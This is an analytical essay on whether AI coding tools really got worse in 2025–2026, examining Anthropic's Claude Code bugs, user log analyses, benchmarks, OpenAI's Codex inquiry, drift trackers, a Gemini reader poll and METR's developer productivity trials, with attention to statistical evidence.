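The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which automated start-to-finish tests never include. Many staff were using a version meant for testing new features, not the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they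 tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but they are ordinary for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) writes that he had 11 such sessions open and had recently closed dozens more. He estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. A few days of his normal work would have tested the faulty code more often than thousands of uninterrupted benchmark tasks.

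The length limit was an instruction to Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed instructions one line at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one evaluation out of many may show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show a similar drop.

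A formal test revealed a decline that a programmer would almost certainly have missed in her own records. If the limit lowered her success rate from 70% to 67%, she would need roughly 3,800 tasks before the change and 3,800 after it to have a good chance of noticing, and the limit lasted only four days. She might have noticed the shorter answers, but not the worse code. Users still deserve some credit, because Anthropic ran the broader evaluations while investigating their complaints.

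Evaluations can also miss a decline because they score only the final result. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline from an earlier series of bugs, in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude breaks a file, notices and repairs it, a test that checks only the finished program records a success. The programmer sees the wasted time and may have had to step in. Like the near misses on the space shuttle, these recoveries are evidence that a count of successes and failures leaves out.

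### Bugs or deliberate rationing

Anthropic's findings confirm that Claude Code had become worse for many users, but they do not support the theory that the company had secretly weakened the model. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and that the faults did not affect its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude directly. It denied to Axios that a shortage of computing power had prompted the lower effort setting.

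Bad sessions could not have shown whether Anthropic deleted Claude's reasoning on purpose or by mistake. A session in which Claude forgets its own plan is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it remains 1 after a thousand such sessions.

The caching bug is evidence against deliberate rationing of computing power, because it made Anthropic process the same text repeatedly. The evidence from the other two changes is more mixed. Both reduced how much text Claude produced for each request, and Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Users who suspected the company of economising were therefore partly right. But Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting and reversed it after five weeks when users objected, so it looks more like a misjudged compromise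 than a secret downgrade.

All this relies on Anthropic's word. The company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and an honest mistake would damage its reputation less than secret rationing would. Outsiders cannot inspect its servers or internal discussions. Still, Anthropic admits that it chose the wrong default and that its tests failed, and users can check some of its account because instructions to the model and release notes leave traces. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who found the length limit still in place after Anthropic said it had removed it.

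The account also leaves out the failure that Cherny found in the five transcripts. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's review of the evidence, suggests that the caching bug may have been the real cause, since a session that loses its earlier reasoning could look like one that never reasoned. That doesn't fit Cherny's description well, because the bug deleted old reasoning, whereas he reported that Claude had produced none in the steps where it invented facts. Anthropic may have fixed this problem separately or found that Cherny's first diagnosis was wrong, but its account doesn't settle which.

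Anthropic made mistakes in diagnosis even with access to its own systems. Agent Hypervisor quotes Cherny as saying on 12 or 13 April that the company had ruled out harness faults as the reason users were exhausting their allowances. Ten days later Anthropic blamed the caching bug, which is a harness fault. Users had proposed another cause. One had analysed nearly 120,000 requests and concluded that in early March Anthropic had shortened the life of many cached conversations from an hour to five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed the change but said it was intentional and not a regression. Its effect on allowances is still in dispute.

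### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files

Laurenzo's complaint was the most serious attempt to turn an impression into evidence. The data came from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who had kept logs of his Claude Code sessions and had Claude analyse them. Vanik published the analysis under his username, benvanik (2026), as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Several measures became worse:

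| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are the strongest part of the analysis. Rising expectations may lead a programmer to interrupt Claude more often, but they don't change how many files Claude opens before an edit. The logs therefore make it unlikely that users imagined the whole decline. Laurenzo was also right that Anthropic had cut reasoning in a way that hurt difficult work, as the company admitted when it restored the higher effort setting.

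Anthropic's three causes explain little of the decline in Laurenzo's logs, although InfoQ concludes that they align closely with the symptoms she reported. Claude read 6.3 files for each edit in the week of 2 February, 3.2 in the week of 23 February and 1.6 in the last week of the logs. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came before 4 March, when the earliest of the three faults began. Laurenzo also said that no effort setting had fixed the problem in her team's tests. The caching bug began only a week before the logs end, and the length limit came even later.

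Adaptive thinking, which arrived on 9 February, fits the dates better. But Vanik wrote on Hacker News that he had seen shallow reasoning even with adaptive thinking off and effort set to maximum.

Some of the fall may reflect a change in the work. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he ran between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects, and different projects may need different amounts of reading. The number of files read per edit had also fallen before the decline, in a stretch that Vanik regarded as good, from 21.8 in the first few days of the logs to 6.3 the following week. That 71% drop is as large as the one between the "good" and "degraded" periods.

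According to the analysis, the decline also matched "precisely" the dates on which Anthropic began to hide Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. The estimates in the analysis support him, since reasoning had become shorter before Anthropic hid it. Vanik could estimate the length of hidden reasoning from a coded signature attached to it, which correlated with length at 0.97 where both were visible. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March, when nearly all the reasoning was still visible, and about 600 once Anthropic had hidden all of it.

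The evidence for rationing at busy times is weaker still. If Anthropic had been short of computing power, reasoning should have been longer outside working hours, but after 8 March it was 18% shorter. The analysis nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, because the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the longest median came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 samples. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before. Agent Hypervisor repeated the 8.8 figure as a sign that reasoning had come to depend on demand.

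Other striking numbers also come from poor comparisons:

- A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik had written it in response to the decline, and added each phrase after an incident. The earlier zero is therefore nearly meaningless.
- Vanik's use of the word "simplest" in his own prompts rose by 642%. The rates and word counts imply that he used it 4 times before the decline and 19 times after it.
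- The estimated cost of his usage rose from $345 in February to $42,121 in March. The February records are probably incomplete. They imply more than ten tool calls for each request, compared with one or two in March.

The large number of tool calls also makes the analysis look more general than it is. All 234,760 came from one programmer's projects, so they can show in detail what happened to him but not how many other users had the same experience.

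### BridgeBench: 6 tasks against 30

On 12 April BridgeMind, the company that runs the benchmark BridgeBench, published a much simpler claim. The benchmark includes a test of how often models make things up. Opus 4.6 had scored 83.3% and ranked second, but in a new test it scored 68.3% and ranked tenth. BeInCrypto quotes BridgeMind's post: "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED. BridgeBench just proved it." The post spread widely.

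Paul Calcraft, an independent software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from a single result, and BridgeMind had not repeated the test to see how much the score varied by chance.

The extra tasks can account for most of the drop. If the model averaged 85.4% on the six shared tasks and 68.3% on all 30, it averaged about 64% on the other 24. That figure is approximate because Calcraft's numbers seem to use a slightly different score from BridgeMind's headline result. Nobody had tested the model on those 24 tasks the week before, so we don't know whether it would have done better on them at that time.

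Six tasks would have been too few even if the new tasks had been no harder. Passing five of six tasks gives a score of 83.3%, and a model that passes 68.3% of tasks in the long run would pass at least five of six about 38% of the time. BridgeMind could easily have obtained both scores from the same unchanged model. A 13-point change on one of the shared tasks would be enough to produce the 2.2-point fall across them.

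The timing also counts against BridgeMind's conclusion. By 12 April Anthropic had restored the higher effort setting and fixed the caching bug, and it had not yet added the length limit, so none of the three known faults would have affected an up-to-date copy of Claude Code that day. If BridgeMind tested the model through the API, the faults would not have affected the test on any day.

Vanik's logs were better evidence because they contained thousands of observations from each period and tracked the same behaviour from week to week. Other people could compare the dates with changes to the product and see where the explanation failed, whereas the benchmark gave them only two numbers. But a benchmark's tasks can stay the same, while the work recorded in logs may change when a programmer starts a new project. If BridgeMind had run the same 30 tasks about 30 times on each date, it would have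 had a good chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80%.

Other figures from this period have similar problems. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nobody can tell how strong that evidence is without knowing the number of tasks and how he combined the three measures. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse during March.

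### Why many independent users can detect a small decline

Suppose a fault raises the share of bad sessions from 2% to 3%. A programmer who has 100 sessions before the fault and 100 after it can expect two bad sessions in the first period and three in the second. Without the fault, she would still have about a 40% chance of seeing more bad sessions in the second period than in the first. With the fault, the chance is about 59%, so her impression that the tool has become worse has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

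Now suppose someone surveys 100 such programmers who have not spoken to one another. About 40 will report a decline if nothing has changed, and about 59 if the fault is real. If nothing has changed, 59 or more will report a decline in fewer than one in 5,000 surveys. A large group also works in more ways, including some that the company's staff and tests may have missed, such as leaving a session overnight.

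Public complaints are harder to interpret than a survey, because users who notice no problems rarely post. Anthropic's user base was also growing fast, so complaints would have risen even if quality had not changed. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. To judge them, it needed to know how many complaints that many users would make in an ordinary month. The three faults also affected different users at different times, so the reports did not all describe the same problem.

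Publicity makes the number of complaints even less informative. By mid-April, posts about Laurenzo's analysis, a viral summary claiming a 67% drop and the BridgeBench score were circulating and, according to VentureBeat, reinforcing one another. If 2% of sessions go badly even when nothing is wrong, about 64% of people who have 50 sessions in a week will have at least one bad one. Most of them would have blamed bad luck or their own instructions before the publicity, but now the bad session seems to confirm what they have read.

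If publicity gives a thousand reports a correlation of just 0.05 with one another, they provide as much information as about 20 independent reports, according to the formula for repeated trials. Complaints from early March, before the best-known posts, therefore deserve more weight than the same number from mid-April.

Some complaints came from people whom the known faults should not have affected. On Hacker News, one programmer saw the same decline when using Claude through GitHub's Copilot, a different product. Another had used Claude for months with a harness that had barely changed, and concluded that the model had become worse. If Anthropic is right that its API was unaffected, these users were mistaken or had met some other problem, perhaps with adaptive thinking. Anthropic could learn more by comparing how much the rate of complaints rose among API users and among Claude Code users.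 A much larger rise among Claude Code users would make the harness the likelier cause, while equal rises would make publicity or a fault in the model likelier.

A complaint that comes with a transcript remains useful after publicity, because what Claude did in a session does not depend on what the user read afterwards. The five transcripts Cherny read were enough to rule out the default effort setting as the cause in those sessions. Anthropic said it found the faults thanks to users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

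## Codex in 2025 and the daily trackers: complaints without one large cause

Six months before Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to three faults, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found several small problems but no large one.

Reports that Codex had got worse increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the tool "really good while it was still in preview" and almost unusable afterwards. Others wrote that it kept hanging, and one asked whether there was an outage. Hanging is a different fault from writing bad code, so people who agreed that Codex had degraded may have been describing different problems.

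### What OpenAI examined

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the inquiry. Staff had noticed no decline in Codex when they used it for their own work, and the product's main metrics showed none. A group of engineers nevertheless spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. All employees switched to the setup that outside customers used. OpenAI also improved the command for reporting a bad session, so that engineers could trace a conversation to the hardware that had processed it. The engineers worked through more than 100 reports a day.

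The engineers checked whether user retention, meaning whether people kept using Codex from hour to hour, varied with the hardware, the software version, the time of day or the user's subscription. They ran evaluations on every version of the Codex program since 0.40, and tested the effects of web search and of two months of changes to the model's instructions. They also reread more than 100 code changes to the service that passes requests to the model. The only difference they found in those requests was two extra line breaks, which did no harm.

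OpenAI concluded that it had not found a "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller problems:

| Problem | What OpenAI found | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Worse results in evaluations | "Slight", with no figure |
| Repeated summaries of long conversations | Worse results as the number of summaries in a session rose | No figure, but a growing share of sessions |
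| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again | Some reports |
| Slow tasks | The model kept retrying with longer time limits | A few sessions |
| Sampling bug | Answers switched language in mid-sentence | Under 0.25% of sessions |

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation has nearly filled that space, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the original and continues from the summary. In a long session, the model may be working from a summary of a summary, without details that the user gave it hours earlier. OpenAI improved the process and added a warning to keep conversations short.

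Only the sampling bug has a published rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can add up the effects of all the faults and compare the total with the complaints. That rate shows how a rare fault can seem common. A programmer with 80 sessions a month would have had at most an 18% chance of meeting the bug. But if all users together had 100,000 sessions a day, the bug would have affected up to 250 of them, enough to produce many forum posts about answers that switch into Korean.

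OpenAI also found that users' setups had become more complex, with more outside tools connected to Codex through MCP, a standard for linking AI models to other software. Each tool gives the model more instructions to read and more options to choose from, and Codex did better with simple setups in OpenAI's evaluations. A programmer who has added ten tools since the summer may therefore get worse results from an unchanged model, though OpenAI did not report how much worse.

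### A fault the inquiry missed

The inquiry missed one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch (2026) traced it to version 0.43, which OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025. A new security measure deleted settings that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. Most users did not depend on these settings, but for some who did scientific computing or used graphics processors, programs that Codex ran could no longer find their fast libraries and switched to slow ones without an error message. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Some work on graphics processors ran 100 to 300 times slower.

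The programmer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked johnzfitch in the release notes.

OpenAI's evaluations had included the faulty version, but they presumably ran on machines that did not need the deleted settings. The fault did not change the model, so it does not refute OpenAI's conclusion about a general decline. But the users it affected were right that Codex was slow, and the slowness had a single large cause. A search for a pattern across all users can easily miss a severe fault in a small group.

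OpenAI may also have lost some evidence during its inquiry, because it removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a software change on or off) while it was still looking for causes. Removing them was a sensible way to simplify the system, but if one of the flags had been giving some users a harmful setting, its removal could have ended the harm before anyone identified the cause.

### Why a stable system can seem to get worse

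Some evidence supports repeated summaries and more complex setups as explanations for the complaints, because OpenAI saw both become more common and its evaluations linked both to worse results. Other explanations are plausible, but the inquiry did not measure them.

As people come to trust a tool, they may give it harder work. Suppose Codex succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A programmer who begins with one hard task in five will see it succeed 84% of the time. Once half her tasks are hard, it will succeed 75% of the time, and her failure rate will have risen by more than half. She may not notice that her tasks have become harder, since a request to "add a button" becomes harder as the program around it grows. OpenAI found that the number of exchanges and the amount of text per session had held fairly steady for several weeks, which is weak evidence against a sudden change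 in how people worked, but it did not measure how hard the tasks were.

A lucky start can also make a tool seem to get worse. If a tool succeeds 70% of the time, about 3% of new users will see it succeed on all of their first ten tasks. On average, these users will see three failures in the next ten. They are also the people most likely to have praised the tool, recommended it and paid for it, so their disappointment will be noticeable. Any popular product must have some users like this, but nobody knows what share of the Codex complaints came from them.

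Fading novelty is harder to test because it changes the user's standards but not the results. One developer of a consumer AI product wrote on Hacker News that experienced users always say the model is getting worse, even when all his statistics show otherwise. Several times he had mistakenly announced an improvement before it went live, and users immediately praised the return of the missing quality. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that expectation alone can change how good a model seems.

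Users also cannot rule out a real but undisclosed change. According to *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), people who use Codex's command-line program through a ChatGPT account cannot see which model handled each request. Complaints returned with later models. In March 2026, everyone who replied to a forum post titled "GPT-5.4 has significantly degraded in Codex" agreed with it. Their agreement is weak evidence because satisfied users rarely post.

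### How a daily tracker tests for a decline

An independent tracker avoids most of these problems by giving the system the same tasks every day and counting how many it completes, so the tasks don't get harder and the standard for completing them doesn't rise.

MarginLab runs a daily tracker for Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a daily run of 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. MarginLab uses the ordinary Claude Code program, so its scores reflect both the model and the harness. It started the tracker in response to Anthropic's account of the 2025 bugs.

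Suppose the true success rate is 55%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

A day with a score at least 8 points too low would then come about once in eight days with no change in the system. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires about two standard errors. More runs make smaller changes detectable:

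| Runs | Standard error | Significant fall, if the old rate is known exactly | Significant fall from an earlier period of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 7.0 points | 13.8 points | 19.5 points |
| 350 (one week) | 2.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 1.3 points | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

MarginLab's published thresholds are 13.8, 4.8 and 2.3 points, close to those in the third column. Under both sets of thresholds, a 4-point fall over four weeks is significant but an 8-point fall in one day is not.

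These thresholds only limit false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, a tracker needs more data. At 50 runs a day, and with the old rate known exactly, it would need about six days to detect a fall of 8 points, 24 days for 4 points and 97 days for 2 points. If a company introduced a fault that lowered the rate by 4 points and removed it a week later, the tracker would probably show no significant change.

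In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a significant fall of about 4 points over the previous month. On Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, objected that running 50 tasks once a day was too little. He would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five times a day would reduce the daily standard error to 1.3 points. MarginLab put the cost of its 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 at API prices, so 1,500 runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

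Another critic noted that MarginLab seemed to allow for chance error in only one of the two scores. If the earlier score also came from a limited number of runs, the threshold should be higher, as in the last column of the table. With 1,400 runs in each period, a 4-point fall would still slightly exceed that higher threshold.

However, the tracker may be more sensitive than its thresholds imply, because the formula treats each day's tasks as a fresh random sample, while MarginLab repeats a fixed set. A task that is always too hard adds nothing to the daily variation. In the experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between questions accounted for about 30% to 77% of the variation in results. If the same holds here, the standard error of one day's score is between 3.4 and 5.9 points instead of 7. Even at 3.4 points, the score would be at least 8 points low by chance about three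 days a year.

The fall in January could have come from the model, the harness or overloaded servers, and the score does not distinguish between them. The co-author of SWE-bench regarded overloaded servers as noise. Others replied that users who get worse code at busy times want the tracker to include that effect. An engineer at Anthropic told the same forum that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. That fault cannot explain the whole monthly fall, because even if it had affected three days of runs, the score would have had to drop by 40 points on each of them.

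Frequent checking is also a problem because even small false-alarm rates add up, as *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, points out. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one daily check would give about 18 false alarms a year. Another tracker, AI Stupid Level, tests 25 models on coding, reasoning and tool use, which makes 75 series of scores. At the same rate, it would raise nearly four false alarms a day.

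AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* explains how the tracker tries to avoid this with the Page-Hinkley test. For each series, the tracker adds up how far each day's median score falls below the running average, after subtracting a small tolerance. Good and bad days tend to cancel out, while a lasting decline makes the total grow. The tracker raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point to pass a threshold. For coding, the tolerance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting fall of 5 points (0.05) adds about 0.04 a day and sets off the alarm after roughly eight days, but a lasting fall of 1 point may never set it off.

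More runs cannot make up for tasks that differ from a user's own. A programmer who returns to sessions after lunch could meet a fault that a tracker's uninterrupted runs never trigger, as happened with one of the Claude Code bugs that spring. Automated tests also don't measure everything programmers care about. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the benchmark's tests. If the code becomes harder to read but still works, users may notice a decline while the pass rate stays the same.

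### The Gemini poll of autumn 2026

Google received similar complaints about Gemini, the name of both its AI models and the assistant built on them. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, who oversees the Gemini app, asked people on X what it still did badly. He got more than 1,700 replies and responded to ten of the problems, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). By August, users were reporting endless loops of text, forgotten context and replies in the wrong language, as Shapiro (2026) describes in *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?*

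On 14 October the technology website Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had "gotten worse in recent months", and more than 1,200 voted. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports that just over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no and 14.6% were unsure. The rest did not use Gemini. Among those who did, nearly 65% said yes.

With 1,200 votes, the margin of chance error is only about 3 points. But readers chose whether to vote, which can bias the result however many votes there are. The poll also appeared in an article headlined *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), which quoted complaints from Reddit and called Gemini's performance as a phone and car assistant "horrendous". If only 30% of the readers who use Gemini thought it had got worse, but they were about four times as likely to vote as the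 others, the poll would still show 65%.

The voters may also have been judging different things. Google had replaced its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini in September. In another poll of the site's readers, only 13% called Gemini an improvement, as Walker (2026) reports in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*. Someone who can no longer get directions by voice in their car could reasonably vote that Gemini is worse, even if the model answers written questions as well as before.

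Many people had also just lost access to the better models. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* states that from 9 October, five days before the poll began, people without a subscription would get only Flash-Lite, the lowest of three tiers. For them, Gemini could get worse even if no model changed. The cuts were also unpopular for reasons other than quality. In *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026), just under 60% of more than 3,300 voters objected to Google taking away features that people already had. According to *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026), subscribers to the cheapest paid plan were not due to lose the top models until 13 November, after the poll.

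The October cuts cannot explain complaints that began in June, although Google had also changed its usage limits in May. Asking voters which plan they used would have helped separate these explanations. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept every model, so if they reported a decline as often as free users did, the cuts would be an unlikely cause. Repeating the poll every few months would also show how many readers say "worse" in ordinary times.

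The poll is therefore good evidence that many readers were dissatisfied, but weak evidence that a Gemini model had declined. AI Stupid Level detected no decline on 8 November, when none of the three Gemini models it tests was below its recent baseline and none of its alarms had gone off. But it tests models through the API, so it would miss a fault in the Gemini app or the car assistant. Comparing models with a recent baseline could also miss a decline from months earlier. Google has confirmed that it restricted access to its better models and has acknowledged shortcomings in the app, but it has not confirmed that any model got worse.

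## Programmers who felt faster: the METR trials

The people who complained about Codex and Gemini were judging how often a product failed. Programmers also form strong impressions of how much time AI saves them, which concern its usefulness rather than its failures. METR tested these impressions with a randomised trial, which nobody did for the complaints. Chance decided which tasks people did with AI, so METR could compare the time they thought they had saved with the time they did save.

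### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

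Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, they could not seem more productive with AI just by dividing the same work into more pieces.

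When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. All developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

METR estimated the effect of AI with the formula

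log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, included to adjust for the task's difficulty. The proportional change in time with AI is e^β − 1, which was estimated as a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted average time was 34% higher with AI, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

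Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecasts before each task | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but the 20% reduction in time that they perceived is about five standard errors away from the measured result.

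### Why experience did not correct the impression

The developers had recorded the times themselves, so they had the evidence against their impression that AI made them faster. But they did each task only once, and a programmer who has just spent 90 minutes on a bug with AI never finds out whether it would have taken her 70 minutes or 120 without it. In laboratory studies of learning from feedback, by contrast, participants often see the right answer after every trial.

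Tasks vary too much for a developer to detect a modest difference by comparing her average times with and without AI over a short record. The width of METR's confidence interval implies that, even after adjusting for developers' time forecasts, a task could easily take half or almost twice the expected time. Each developer completed about 15 tasks. If AI slowed every developer by 19%, about three in ten would still have found a speed-up in their own records by chance. This fits METR's estimates for individual developers, 75% of whom were slower with AI. The other 25% may have looked faster only by chance, so their results are weak evidence that AI helped them.

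A programmer testing herself would need about 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. That is about 800 hours of work at the trial's average of two hours per task, and she would have to flip a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI.

Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. The screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the results and doing nothing visible. One developer said that a task with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. METR did not test whether easier work seems shorter. But 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, so they probably got something from it besides speed.

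Engineers can be satisfied with a tool that they say saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers who had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied with it, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

Although the developers in METR's trial were wrong about how much AI helped them overall, they were roughly right about which tasks it would help with most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was largest where they had forecast the smallest savings.

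### Objections to the slowdown

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code.

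Critics might instead suspect a fault in the experiment. METR checked several:

| Possible fault | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Developers were new to Cursor | Those who had used it before were slowed by a similar amount |
| They reported their times wrongly | Screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, and reported times gave 24% for the same tasks |
| They used AI when it was forbidden | This happened in 3 of 54 recordings |
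| They abandoned hard tasks when they had no AI | Developers who completed all their tasks were slowed by 21% |
| They disliked the unfamiliar editor | Those who used similar editors with and without AI were slowed by 24% |

The comparisons between groups of developers are weak because the trial was small. If METR split the tasks in half, the results for the two halves would have to differ by more than 35 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. So a "similar" slowdown among experienced Cursor users does not rule out a substantial benefit from experience.

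The evidence that long experience makes developers faster with AI is weaker still. The only developer known at first to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed more practice. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks reduced the speed-up among developers with more than 50 hours to about zero.

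Another objection is that developers did more within each task when AI made it easier to add extra work. They wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the task's forecast length, although a difference that large could be due to chance. METR replies that developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others. This only partly answers the objection, because it relies on developers' own judgement of whether their tasks had grown.

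Becker and colleagues agree with critics that the result is narrow. They warn that it does not show AI slows most programmers, or that it would slow these ones on a new or unfamiliar project. They also expected better models to change the result. In an early sign that recruiting for such trials could become a problem, one developer said he was unlikely to join another because he did not want to do half his work without AI.

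### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results the following February. The trial included 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
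|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial: 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial: 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR wrote the new results as "-18%" and "-4%", where a minus sign means less time, and some readers took them for slowdowns. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that overstated the -18% result by presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

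Neither result is statistically significant, because both intervals include zero. The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance, because a shift from 19% more time to 18% less would occur only about 2% of the time if the effect of AI had stayed the same. However, this compares all 16 original developers with the ten who came back.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

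Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If she submits all ten, the trial will measure a saving of about 28%. If she withholds the three with 80% savings, it will measure 5%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because she removes the tasks before they are randomly assigned. Adding more developers would not help if they all did the same.

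After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

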